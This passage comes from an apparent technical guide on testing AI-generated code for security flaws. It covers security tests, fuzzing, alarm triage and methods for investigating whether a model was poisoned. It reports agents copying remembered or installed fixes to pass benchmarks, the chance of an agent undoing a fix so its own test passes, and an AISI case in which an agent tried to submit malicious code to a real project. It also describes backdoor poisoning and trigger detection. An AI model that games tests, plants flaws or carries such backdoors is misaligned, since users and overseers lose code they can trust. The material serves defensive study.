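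The ranking also depends on whether remembered fixes count. The fixes are public, and models have probably seen many of them in training. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a solution for the content management system Plone that reproduced the original programmers' security comments word for word, though nothing in the task mentioned them. In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the repaired library in the project's folder and copied the function from it. Of 182 confirmed cases of cheating, 137 involved fixes remembered from training. The table excludes such solutions. If remembered fixes counted, Opus 5 would score 46.4%, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 41.3%. A remembered fix still protects whoever uses it, but it is little evidence of how the model will handle a company's private code. A language model makes the final decision on each suspected case, so the corrected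 scores are uncertain too.

The original scoring had a simpler fault. It compared the number of failed tests with the number expected, without checking which tests had failed. In a task from the image library Pillow, it allowed three failures and counted two, so it passed the solution even though one of the failed tests was the only security test.

Some of the security tests were also too strict, because they checked for the original programmers' method instead of the protection. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all the tests by hand and rewrote the overly strict ones they found, and Endor Labs leaves a few remaining tasks out of its scores. Even a fair test covers only the vulnerability that the project once had, so a solution that passes may contain a different one.

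None of the three benchmarks shows that agents write worse code than people. In SusVibes and SecureVibeBench, a human programmer got every task wrong the first time, so the original human code would score zero.

### Tests for what must not happen

A security test sends a request that the program should refuse and checks that it does. For the invoice page, it could look like this, where `log_in` is a helper that switches to the named user:

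```python
def test_invoice_is_private(client):
    log_in(client, "ben")
    assert client.get("/invoices/1042").status_code == 200

    log_in(client, "ana")
    assert client.get("/invoices/1042").status_code == 404
```

The last line fails on the flawed function because Ana gets Ben's invoice with status 200, the code for success. On the repaired function, she gets 404, "not found", and the test passes. The first half of the test guards against a common mistake. If the test database has no invoice 1042, everybody gets 404, and a test with only the second half would pass on the flawed code.

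The surest way to check a security test is to run it on code that has the flaw. For every task, Zhao and colleagues required the vulnerable version to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, the repaired version to pass both, and the version without the feature to fail both. A team can do the same by temporarily removing the ownership check and confirming that the security test fails.

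The faulty repair that takes `owner_id` from the web address needs a further test. If Ana requests `/invoices/1042` without an owner number, Flask returns an error because the value is missing, and a test that accepts any error as a refusal would pass despite the flaw. The tester also has to send Ben's customer number in the address, as an attacker would, and check that Ana still doesn't get the invoice.

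An application with a hundred pages needs this kind of test for most of them. It helps to keep a table of which types of user may open each page, and to have one test check every combination. The test can also get the list of pages from the web framework and fail if any page is missing from the table, so that an agent can't add an invoice PDF without somebody deciding who may see it.

Fixed security tests are also useful for comparing agents. In April 2026, Ong and Vikati had Claude Code and Codex build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and administrator controls, and ran the same 33 attacks on each result (*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, 2026). They attribute most of the difference in scores to the web framework, so a team that tries this should test the agents on the framework it uses.

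Ready-made attack tools can be used without knowledge of the application, but they only try general attacks. Andročec ran three on the web applications in his experiment. ZAP examined the responses for problems such as missing security headers, Nikto requested addresses where risky files are often found, and sqlmap tried SQL injection. Some applications answer every address with the same page, which led Nikto to report files that didn't exist. Andročec set aside 832 of the 7,553 findings from all his scanners as likely false alarms, including some of these. Eight of the 400 applications didn't start properly, so these tools couldn't test them.

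### Rules checked on generated inputs

A security test uses inputs that somebody chose. In a property-based test, a person writes a rule that should always hold, and a library generates hundreds of inputs and looks for one that breaks it. The `transfer` function let a sender gain money by sending −500. This test, written for the Python library Hypothesis, checks that no transfer raises the sender's balance:

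```python
@given(balance=st.integers(0, 10_000), amount=st.integers(-10_000, 10_000))
def test_sender_never_gains(balance, amount):
    sender, recipient = Account(balance), Account(0)
    try:
        transfer(sender, recipient, amount)
    except ValueError:
        pass
    assert sender.balance <= balance
```

Hypothesis picks a balance and an amount, runs the transfer and checks the last line. The test ignores `ValueError`, which is the function's normal response to an amount that is too large. About half of the possible amounts are negative, so the test soon fails. Hypothesis then looks for a simpler input that still fails, and will probably report a balance of 0 and an amount of −1, which is much easier to understand than a failure with 7,316 and −4,882.

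The test could find the flaw without anyone thinking of a negative amount, but only because its inputs were allowed to be negative. If the programmer had written `st.integers(1, 10_000)` for the amount, because payments are positive, the test would have been based on the same assumption as the flawed code and passed every time. A test of the rule "the two balances always add up to the same total", which sounds like a good rule for a payment system, would also miss the flaw, because whatever the sender gains the recipient loses.

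A vulnerability in the Python library `html-sanitizer`, which became a SusVibes task, shows how tests can miss a flaw when their inputs are too narrow. The library removes dangerous code from web text. The vulnerable version then converted unusual characters, including the full-width "＜" used in some East Asian text, to their ordinary forms. If an attacker wrote a script with full-width brackets, the library treated it as harmless text and then turned the brackets into real ones. A test could correctly check that the output never contains a script, but it would miss this flaw if it generated only characters from an English keyboard. The fix was to convert the characters before removing dangerous code.

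### Fuzzing and memory checkers

Fuzzing runs a program on far more inputs, often thousands a second, and needs less of a rule, since the simplest fuzzers only look for crashes. Modern fuzzers also learn which inputs are worth building on:

1. Start with a few valid inputs, such as small image files.
2. Pick one and change it at random, for example by flipping a bit, deleting a section or repeating one.
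3. Run the program and record which parts of the code it executes.
4. Keep the new input if it reached code that no earlier input had reached. Otherwise discard it.
5. Save any input that makes the program crash or hang, and repeat from step 2.

Step 4 can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with the four characters `INV1`. Each character is one byte with 256 possible values, so four random bytes are right once in about 4.3 billion tries. At a thousand tries a second, that takes around 50 days. But if the program checks one character at a time, a file with the right first character reaches the second comparison. The fuzzer keeps that file and only has to find the next character. Each character then takes about 256 tries, or roughly a thousand for all four, if every try changes the right byte.

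If the program compares all four characters at once, a partly correct file reaches no new code, so the fuzzer makes no progress. It then needs a valid starting file, a list of useful words or an SMT solver that calculates the missing value.

Many memory errors don't cause a crash. The off-by-one error in `strcpy` writes a single zero byte past the end of a 16-byte space, and the program usually keeps running. A runtime memory checker detects the error. AddressSanitizer, the best known, places forbidden zones around each piece of memory and adds a check before reads and writes. When the program touches a forbidden zone, the checker stops it and reports the line responsible.

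To fuzz one function, a programmer writes a short harness that passes it the fuzzer's data. This one assumes that the flawed length check is in a function called `set_name`:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char input[64];
    if (size >= sizeof(input)) return 0;
    memcpy(input, data, size);
    input[size] = '\0';
    set_name(input);
    return 0;
}
```

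Compiling the harness and the function with `clang -g -fsanitize=fuzzer,address` adds the fuzzer and the checker, AddressSanitizer. The fuzzer will soon try a text of exactly 16 characters, and AddressSanitizer will stop the program. Without AddressSanitizer, the program could run on the same input without a visible error.

The checker misses writes that jump over the forbidden zone into other valid memory and writes that spill from one field of a record into the next. It also slows the program, typically to about half speed, so teams mostly use it for testing and not in the finished product.

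Memory checkers don't detect flaws like the one in the invoice function. A fuzzer could request thousands of invoice numbers while logged in as Ana, and the program would return other customers' invoices without crashing. To detect the flaw, the fuzzer needs an application-specific check, such as whether every invoice it receives belongs to Ana. Generating many inputs then adds little, because the check fails on the first invoice that belongs to Ben.

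### What testing does not reach

Test suites often come with a coverage figure, the share of lines that ran during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning, since a test can't expose a flaw in code that never ran. High coverage doesn't rule out flaws, because it only counts lines that exist and can't reveal a missing check. One ordinary request from Ana for her own invoice runs every line of the invoice function, so coverage is 100% even though the flaw is still there.

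Some flaws appear only when another part of the system fails. To expose the one in `may_open`, a tester has to replace the permission service with one that always returns an error. Others appear only with particular settings, such as the flaw in OpenClaw that let everyone in when the list of permitted users was empty. Tests that use only the default settings, or a list with somebody on it, will miss that flaw.

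Whether a test exposes a flaw can also depend on the processor. A memory size calculation that wraps round on a 32-bit system can give the correct result on a 64-bit one. A company that fuzzes its code on 64-bit servers but sells it on 32-bit devices could therefore run the fuzzer for years without seeing the failure. The tests should run on a build for the same kind of processor as the product.

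Timing flaws are difficult to trigger because the interval in which they can occur may last less than a thousandth of a second. Sending two transfers of 80 from an account that holds 100 will only sometimes expose a check that relies on an outdated balance. A better test pauses the first transfer after its balance check until the second has passed its own. If both payments then go out, the test has exposed the flaw and can reproduce it on the next run. However, the tester can write this test only if they already suspect a flaw between the balance check and the payment.

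A long run without failures is some evidence that failures are rare. If a million independent random inputs cause no failure, the failure rate for inputs of that kind is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. This calculation applies only loosely to a fuzzer, because its inputs aren't independent. It also doesn't measure the risk from attackers, who don't choose inputs at random. A flaw that one input in four billion triggers is very unlikely to show up in such a run, but an attacker who reads the code can produce that input on the first attempt.

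### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Coding agents usually write tests for their own code, and these tests can repeat the code's mistakes. An agent that writes a function letting any logged-in customer open any invoice could also write a test that requests Ben's invoice as Ana and checks for status 200. The test would pass until somebody fixed the function. Another agent might then undo the fix to make the test pass again.

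In the YAML task, Kimi-K3 expanded its own tests to 33 checks and still delivered the unsafe reader. That is a single case, but an experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests how often such gaps might occur. They asked the agent to pick the weaknesses relevant to each task from a list before it wrote any code. It picked about seven per task, although the average task had only one. When the resulting code worked but was insecure, the agent's picks had included only 56% of the actual weaknesses, compared with 67% for secure solutions.

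An agent that wrote security tests from its own list would therefore have had no test for the real flaw in over 40% of the insecure cases. In the rest, it had named the right weakness but still written vulnerable code, so a test might have caught the mistake. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured which weaknesses the agent named, not how good its tests were. Still, it suggests that an agent's own security tests are useful but not enough on their own.

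It makes sense to have a person or a different model write the security tests from the original request, before seeing the code. A test writer who hasn't seen the code can't copy its assumptions, but may still make some of the same common ones. As with a scanner's settings, a person should approve any change the coding agent makes to these tests.

Running code also works best alongside reading. Fable 5.1 was the only model on Endor Labs' leaderboard to solve a task from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The original code published the error log at an address that anyone on the network could open without logging in. The agent found the risk while reading the file-serving code, which skips the login check. It then ran tests to compare the program's behaviour before and after its change. A single request for the log without a login would have exposed the flaw, but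 only if someone had thought to test for it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Language models can help where fuzzers get stuck by writing harnesses, producing valid starting files and proposing repairs for the failures that a fuzzer finds. The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025, tested such combinations. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it the largest competition to date for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. It used real open-source software, whereas DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, used simplified programs built for the contest.

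The final had three practice rounds and a scored round, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes one of the competing systems. The organizers added vulnerabilities to projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. Teams couldn't intervene once the round began, and each had a limited budget for computing and language models. Systems scored points for finding vulnerabilities and for repairing them.

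DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Together, the seven finalists found 54 of the 70 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities that the organizers hadn't planted, and repaired 11 of those. The average cost was about $152 per piece of software examined.

These results are combined across systems, so a company that runs only one should expect it to find fewer flaws. The systems also had an advantage because projects in OSS-Fuzz already have harnesses, while most companies would have to write their own. A contest built on a fuzzing service favours flaws that set off an alarm when the program runs, so a system could do very well in it and still miss the flaw in the invoice function.

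The finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software. Later work has concentrated on repair. *PatchIsland* (2026), for example, describes a system that coordinates several language model agents to repair vulnerabilities as they turn up. It also notes that the competition's organizers checked the submitted repairs by hand afterwards.

A repair can stop the reported failure without removing the flaw. Suppose a fuzzer reports that a 16-character name overflows the 16-byte space in `set_name`, and an agent responds by enlarging the space to 17 bytes. The reported input no longer causes a failure, and the functional tests still pass. But the flawed check compares the name's length with the size of the space, so it now allows 17 characters, which need 18 bytes. Running the fuzzer again after the repair would expose the remaining overflow within moments.

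## Checking whether a flaw was planted

Suppose an agent leaves the ownership check out of the invoice page, then the PDF page, then a page for delivery addresses. The team should fix all three first, but what else it has to check depends on the cause. A standing instruction and a scanner rule may be enough if the model tends to omit ownership checks, but if somebody tampered with the model, the team has to review all the code the model has written again.

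### Where a recurring flaw can come from

A flaw in generated code most likely comes from the model's ordinary habits. Models repeat their mistakes, such as inventing the same package names, so a recurring flaw is weak evidence that someone planted it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about code. An untampered model that has just written the word "month" may produce nearly the same list of months every time.

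The agent may also have followed instructions hidden in something it read, such as a project file, a bug report or a web page. This is called prompt injection. Investigators may need to search the files for misleading characters as well as read them carefully.

A third possibility is that somebody poisoned the model by tampering with its training data or weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Some poisoned models write the flaw whenever they get a certain kind of task, and others only when the request contains a trigger, a word or phrase the attacker chose.

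Finally, a person may have asked the agent for the flaw, or added it after the agent had finished.

| Source | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| The model's habits | Other models make the same mistake, and irrelevant details make no difference |
| Instructions in a file | The flaw disappears when the agent works without that file |
| A poisoned model | The flaw persists without any suspicious files, and other models rarely produce it or don't react to the same irrelevant detail |
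| A person | The prompt asks for the flaw, or the merged code differs from the agent's output |

An agent can also submit harmful code when nobody has tampered with it or asked it to. *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a case from AISI's own cyber testing. An agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project to solve an exercise AISI had set, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI had given the agent open internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. An investigator should still find out what task an agent was pursuing when it wrote the code.

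### What poisoning experiments have established

Oh and colleagues explain that poisoning a model requires access to the model or its training data. Much of that data comes from public projects that anyone can create, and anyone can publish a modified model for others to download.

The attacker may need very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

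Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share, which would make large models harder to poison. Their finding also held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked.

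However, producing gibberish is much simpler than writing a plausible security flaw, which might take more documents to teach. The models were also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would persist through the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant.

Other experiments have tested whether planted behaviour survives further training, with mixed results. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Anthropic showed that several safety training methods failed to remove planted behaviour. But Anthropic's researchers had not planted it during the original training, and Souly and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive. In one of their own experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted tendency to switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of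 Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cites a specialised training method that made removal more successful even when the defender didn't know the trigger. Ordinary safety training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is clean, though planted behaviour isn't always permanent.

Researchers have produced models whose flawed code passed the scanners and reviewer models of the time. Yan and colleagues report that newer models recognize some of it.

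### Running the investigation

No published study has tested the following procedure as a whole. It puts the cheapest checks first.

1. Save everything that went into the original run: the full prompt with any standing instructions, the files and web pages the agent read, its log, its settings and the exact model version. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a test next month may involve a different model.

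2. Compare the agent's output with the merged code. If the flaw appears only in the merged code, look at who edited it.

3. Read the saved files for text that tells an AI system what to do, then repeat the task without any suspicious file.

4. Generate the same code many times, changing one detail that shouldn't matter. Start each run from a fresh copy of the project, so that the agent can't imitate its earlier answers.

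5. Repeat the comparison with another model. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the best comparison is the original.

Suppose all three flawed pages came from work for a client called Larkfield. The team has the agent write the invoice page 40 times with that name in the project description and 40 times with "Client A" instead. A test logs in as Ana and requests Ben's invoice from each version. The test is better than having a reviewer read the code, because its result can't depend on what the reviewer expects.

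| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larkfield" | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| "Client A" | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The flaw rates are 45% and 20%, a difference of 0.25. To judge whether chance could explain it, the team first combines the groups. Of all 80 versions, 26 are flawed, so the overall rate *p* is 0.325. If the name makes no difference, the typical size of a chance difference (the standard error) is:

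√(*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/40 + 1/40)) = √(0.325 × 0.675 × 0.05) ≈ 0.105

The observed difference is 0.25 / 0.105, or about 2.4 standard errors. If the name had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small counts, gives about 3%. Both figures are below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

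That threshold only makes sense for a single planned comparison. A team that tries 20 irrelevant details can expect about one of them to pass by chance. It should repeat any promising result on new runs, with the number of runs fixed beforehand. Say the team does 100 runs with each name, and the code is flawed in 43 runs with "Larkfield" and 22 with "Client A". The difference is now about 3.2 standard errors, a gap that would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

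A second model, given the same two sets of requests, produces 21 and 20 flawed versions. It also often omits the ownership check, but the client's name doesn't affect how often. So the name doesn't affect all models as it does the first. Even so, about half of the first model's flaws in the Larkfield runs would probably have occurred under any name.

These counts don't show that anyone planted the flaw. The model may have learned it from public code by a real company called Larkfield whose programmers rarely check ownership. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as tampered examples in the training data, a model file that doesn't match the publisher's original, or records of who changed the file.

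A negative result also doesn't rule out a planted flaw. If a detail raises the flaw rate from 20% to 30%, the team needs about 290 runs in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that nobody tried, more runs without that trigger won't reveal it.

### The DeepSeek case

In a well-known report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike described how irrelevant words affected the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase in its standing instructions about whom the code was for. It found that 19% of the code was vulnerable with no such phrase, and 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also found significantly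 less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

The widely quoted "50%" is a rounded-up relative increase, since 27.2% is about 43% higher than 19%. The absolute difference is 8.2 percentage points.

Chance is a more serious possibility than the headline suggests. CrowdStrike ran each task five times, giving 250 outputs per wording, so the Tibet figure corresponds to 68 vulnerable outputs. If the baseline also comes from 250 outputs, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors by the method in the Larkfield example, and chance would produce one that large about 3% of the time. This calculation is rough because five answers to the same task aren't fully independent. CrowdStrike also tested 121 wordings, so even if none had any effect, about six would differ significantly from the baseline. CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting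 for this.

The wordings that CrowdStrike names all involve topics sensitive in China, which is some evidence that the results were not due to chance. However, six of the eight places, groups and disputes on its list were sensitive in China, so some clustering was likely even by chance. A smaller model trained on R1's answers showed the same effects, often more strongly, which is better evidence.

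The scoring could also have contributed to the difference. A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human in 91% of 85 sampled cases. Random mistakes would make a real difference look smaller. But if the generated code repeated the sensitive words and these influenced the judge, its mistakes could create a difference. This is plausible because text around the code changed reviewer models' verdicts in Shahriar and colleagues' experiments. CrowdStrike doesn't report whether it hid the sensitive words from the judge.

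If the effect is real, it could still have several causes. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and finds a side effect more plausible. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, which might then affect unrelated work such as code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, so its training clearly affected how it handled that topic, but refusing a request is a different behaviour from writing insecure code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

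Some of the effect might also come from the instructions being unusual or distracting, whatever their political content. Results from other models given the same wordings would help test this. CrowdStrike tested several other models, but its article gives only their baseline rates.

VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance into a supply-chain vulnerability". That implies intent, which CrowdStrike's evidence doesn't establish. The increase in vulnerable code, from 19% to 27.2%, would also make an unreliable weapon, because most of the code still wasn't vulnerable. Whatever the explanation, a company using the model should test it with the instructions it will actually receive.

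### Looking for tampering in the model

A team that has a model's files can examine the model directly. Poisoned models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them, so Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, prompts the model to reproduce pieces of its training data. It then picks out suspicious phrases and measures each one's effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the request and make its output nearly the same every time. The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of it can also set off the planted behaviour.

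*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models poisoned to write insecure code. Microsoft acknowledges that such open-ended behaviour is harder to detect, and it tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. The scanner also can't examine a model that is available only through a company's online service.

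Yan and colleagues built CodeScan, a scanner for code models. It only needs to send requests and read the answers. The tester names a weakness and supplies the beginnings of 20 programs that a sound model would complete securely. CodeScan has the model continue each one many times, looks for a code structure that keeps recurring, and uses a second model to check whether that structure contains the named weakness. This check is needed because clean models also produce recurring structures. An earlier scanner that looked mainly for repetition wrongly flagged about 70% of the clean models.

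CodeScan flagged every poisoned model in the main test and 2 of the 27 clean ones (7.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 24%). The test used models with about 7 billion parameters and covered only three weaknesses, none of which was a missing ownership check. CodeScan is unlikely to find tampering if the tester doesn't name the right weakness. A positive result doesn't prove tampering, because an untampered model could have learned the same insecure pattern from ordinary public code.

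Some poisoned models have no trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) checks for these by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. It first identifies the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then looks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to one of those tasks but never in the original's. The researchers report that the method worked across a range of settings on 216 poisoned models, with few false alarms on clean ones. However, their attacks planted names or sentences in writing tasks. A security flaw in code can take many forms, and some flaws, such as a missing check, add no wording for the method to find.

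Finding a phrase that makes a model misbehave doesn't prove that somebody planted it. *ToxScreen* (2026) compared four ways of recovering a known trigger. Only the one that ranked candidate phrases by how often they set off the behaviour found the trigger, and it did so wherever the attack worked. The other three found phrases that bypass a model's safety training in general, which is also possible with a clean model. On one poisoned model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close in meaning to the trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour. Such phrases can suggest which details to vary in the next tests.

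Researchers have also looked for signs of a trigger in a model's internal calculations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain internal signals identified requests containing the trigger almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing such a signal may therefore leave the planted behaviour in place.

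## Combining checks and estimating what they miss

A company can afford to run a scanner on every change, but not to have someone read each one closely and attack the running program. It has to choose which changes get the expensive checks, and then estimate how many flaws still get through.

### Choosing the changes

The strongest candidates for combined checks are changes to logins, permissions, payments, cryptography, code that parses files or messages from outside, and the program's list of packages. A single mistake in one of these can give an attacker data, money or control of the server. Large changes are also strong candidates, because they have more places for a flaw and leave a reviewer less time for each line.

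Most of the evidence for this list is indirect. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined about 320 vulnerability fixes written by models. A tenth of them passed every functional test but left the program exploitable. For permission flaws the share was 35%, so passing tests is especially weak evidence that permission code is secure.

A program can select the changes, based on which files each one touches and what it adds. A rule that covers only folders named "login" or "payments" would miss the invoice function, which is stored among ordinary pages, but a rule that selects every change adding a web address would catch it. The coding agent shouldn't decide how risky its own change is.

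Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are flawed, and the rule selects 200 changes for close reading, including 30 of the flawed ones. About one in seven of the selected changes is then flawed, compared with one in 40 of the rest. The company covers 60% of the flawed changes by closely reading a fifth of all changes. The other 20 flawed changes get only the quicker checks, so someone should also read a random sample of the unselected changes. One or two flawed changes in a sample of 50 would be normal, but five would suggest that the rule is too narrow.

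### Layers with a shared blind spot

Say a human reader catches 60% of flaws, a scanner 40% and a reviewer model 70%. If their misses are independent, the share that all three miss is:

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.072

That is 7.2%. But independence is a strong assumption. It means, for example, that the scanner is as likely to catch a flaw the reader overlooked as one the reader found.

Now suppose that 200 of every 1,000 flaws are missing ownership checks, and all three layers overlook every one. To keep the same overall rates, the layers must do better on the other 800, where the reader catches 75%, the scanner 50% and the model 87.5%. Together they miss this many of the 800:

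800 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 12.5

Adding the 200 missing checks gives 212.5 in 1,000, or about 21%, three times the first figure. The three separate catch rates are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them which case applies. At worst, the reader and the scanner catch nothing that the model misses, and 30% of flaws get through.

In this example, tests in which one customer requests another's records would be a better next addition than a fourth general check. If the tests exposed three quarters of the missing access checks, they would lower the total from 21.3% to about 6%. A fourth general check that catches half of the ordinary flaws would lower it only to 20.6%.

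Language models share blind spots. All eight agents in SecPRBench missed the same 23 flaws. *QuiLL* (2025) found that several older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, mostly detected the same vulnerabilities, and that none could explain certain others. Dahiya and colleagues found some safe code that every model flagged. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, whether they approve the code or flag it.

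Checks that work in different ways overlap much less. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four techniques on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code: manual attacks using planned test cases, improvised manual attacks, two tools that attack the running program, and two scanners. Of the 1,033 vulnerabilities found, 1,003 were found by only one technique. Only one vulnerability, an error page that revealed details of the system, was found by all four.

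The scanners found 823 vulnerabilities, far more than any other technique, but the researchers rated only 142 of them as more severe. Improvised attacks found 185, of which 165 were more severe, half of all the more severe vulnerabilities in the study. A team that chose its checks by total count would have dropped improvised attacks.

Checks can also lose their independence when one uses another's output. The reviewer models that Liu and Gao tested missed more flaws when a scanner's notes falsely reported a safeguard. Each check should therefore record a first verdict before it receives the others' results.

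### Sorting the alarms

In the same 1,000 changes, 50 of them flawed, suppose a check catches 80% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 reports, or 30%, are correct. The check wrongly flags just one sound change in ten, but there are 19 times as many sound changes as flawed ones. On the 200 riskier changes alone, it would give 24 true reports and 17 false ones, so 59% would be correct. Of the 865 unflagged changes, 10 (1.2%) are flawed.

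If each report takes 20 minutes to examine, 135 of them take 45 hours. Many teams would rather have a model sort them. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested this on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,325 of them safe. Four scanners together flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, cut that to 6.3%. But when given vulnerable programs, it dismissed 314 of 1,411 (22%) as false alarms.

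At those rates, the agent would cut the 135 reports to about 37, of which 31 would be correct. That list would be much better to work from, but the process would miss 19 of the 50 flawed changes instead of 10.

Most of the flaws the agent wrongly dismissed were of a few kinds. It dismissed about 1% of the SQL injections and 2% of the system command injections, but 77% of the weak encryption and 85% of the weak password-style hashing cases. Xiong and Zhang explain that it sometimes treated reports of weak cryptography as advice on good practice, or assumed protections that weren't there. A team could let a model like this sort injection reports and have a person review the cryptography reports.

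A tool that removes most false alarms can also dismiss many real flaws. On 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, GPT-5 with the agent framework OpenHands recognized 93% of the false alarms, the best result in that test, but dismissed two thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek Chat with the same framework dismissed no real flaws but recognized only 39% of the false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best techniques removed 94% to 98% of false alarms at the Chinese company Tencent. To judge such a figure, a buyer also needs to know what share of the real flaws the tool keeps.

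A model sorts alerts more accurately when it can investigate the code. Xiong and Zhang also used 50 alerts from C and C++ projects, with code newer than the model's training data. SWE-agent recognized 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of 28 real flaws. When it couldn't open other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. The model was also less accurate than the full agent when given all the relevant files in a single prompt, so it apparently needed to follow the evidence step by step.

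Results were much worse on *SastBench* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026), which mixes 299 published vulnerabilities with 2,438 scanner findings. The top-ranked agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept 58% of the vulnerabilities, and 17% of what it kept was real. If it had kept everything, 11% would have been real. Feiglin and Dar assumed that the scanner findings were false without checking each one, so the 17% may be slightly low. The models in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

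A sorting step also needs a safe default for when it fails. *QASecClaw* keeps every alarm in a batch if the model doesn't answer in time or returns an unreadable answer. People should also regularly check a random sample of the dismissed alarms. In the example, the model dismisses about 98 reports, nine of which describe real flaws, so a random sample of 30 would contain about three real flaws on average.

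It may be better to correct the rule that causes the false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) describes changes to CodeQL's rules that removed 409 of 500 false alarms while still detecting 7 of 8 real flaws. Because there were only eight real flaws, the true share detected could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers

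Two people review the same code separately. The first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, which suggests that she finds about half of all flaws. If her 15 are half of the total, the total is 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the checks found 25 different flaws. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, gives an estimated 5 more that remain unseen. Because these numbers are small, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, running from the 25 already found to about 36, even if the method's assumptions hold.

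The team has to record which reviewers found each flaw, because a merged list doesn't show this. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) gives the three counts required, which here are 10 flaws found only by the first reviewer, 5 only by the second and 10 by both. Two reviewers may also be too few, since *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four.

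Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the code also contains 10 missing checks that neither reviewer can recognize. The true total is then 40 and 15 flaws remain, but the reviewers' lists don't change, so the estimate is still 30. A milder version of this problem occurs when some flaws are easier to see than others. Both reviewers find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

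*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that account for some bugs being harder to find than others. These versions can correct for part of this difference, but no formula can count flaws that every reviewer is certain to miss.

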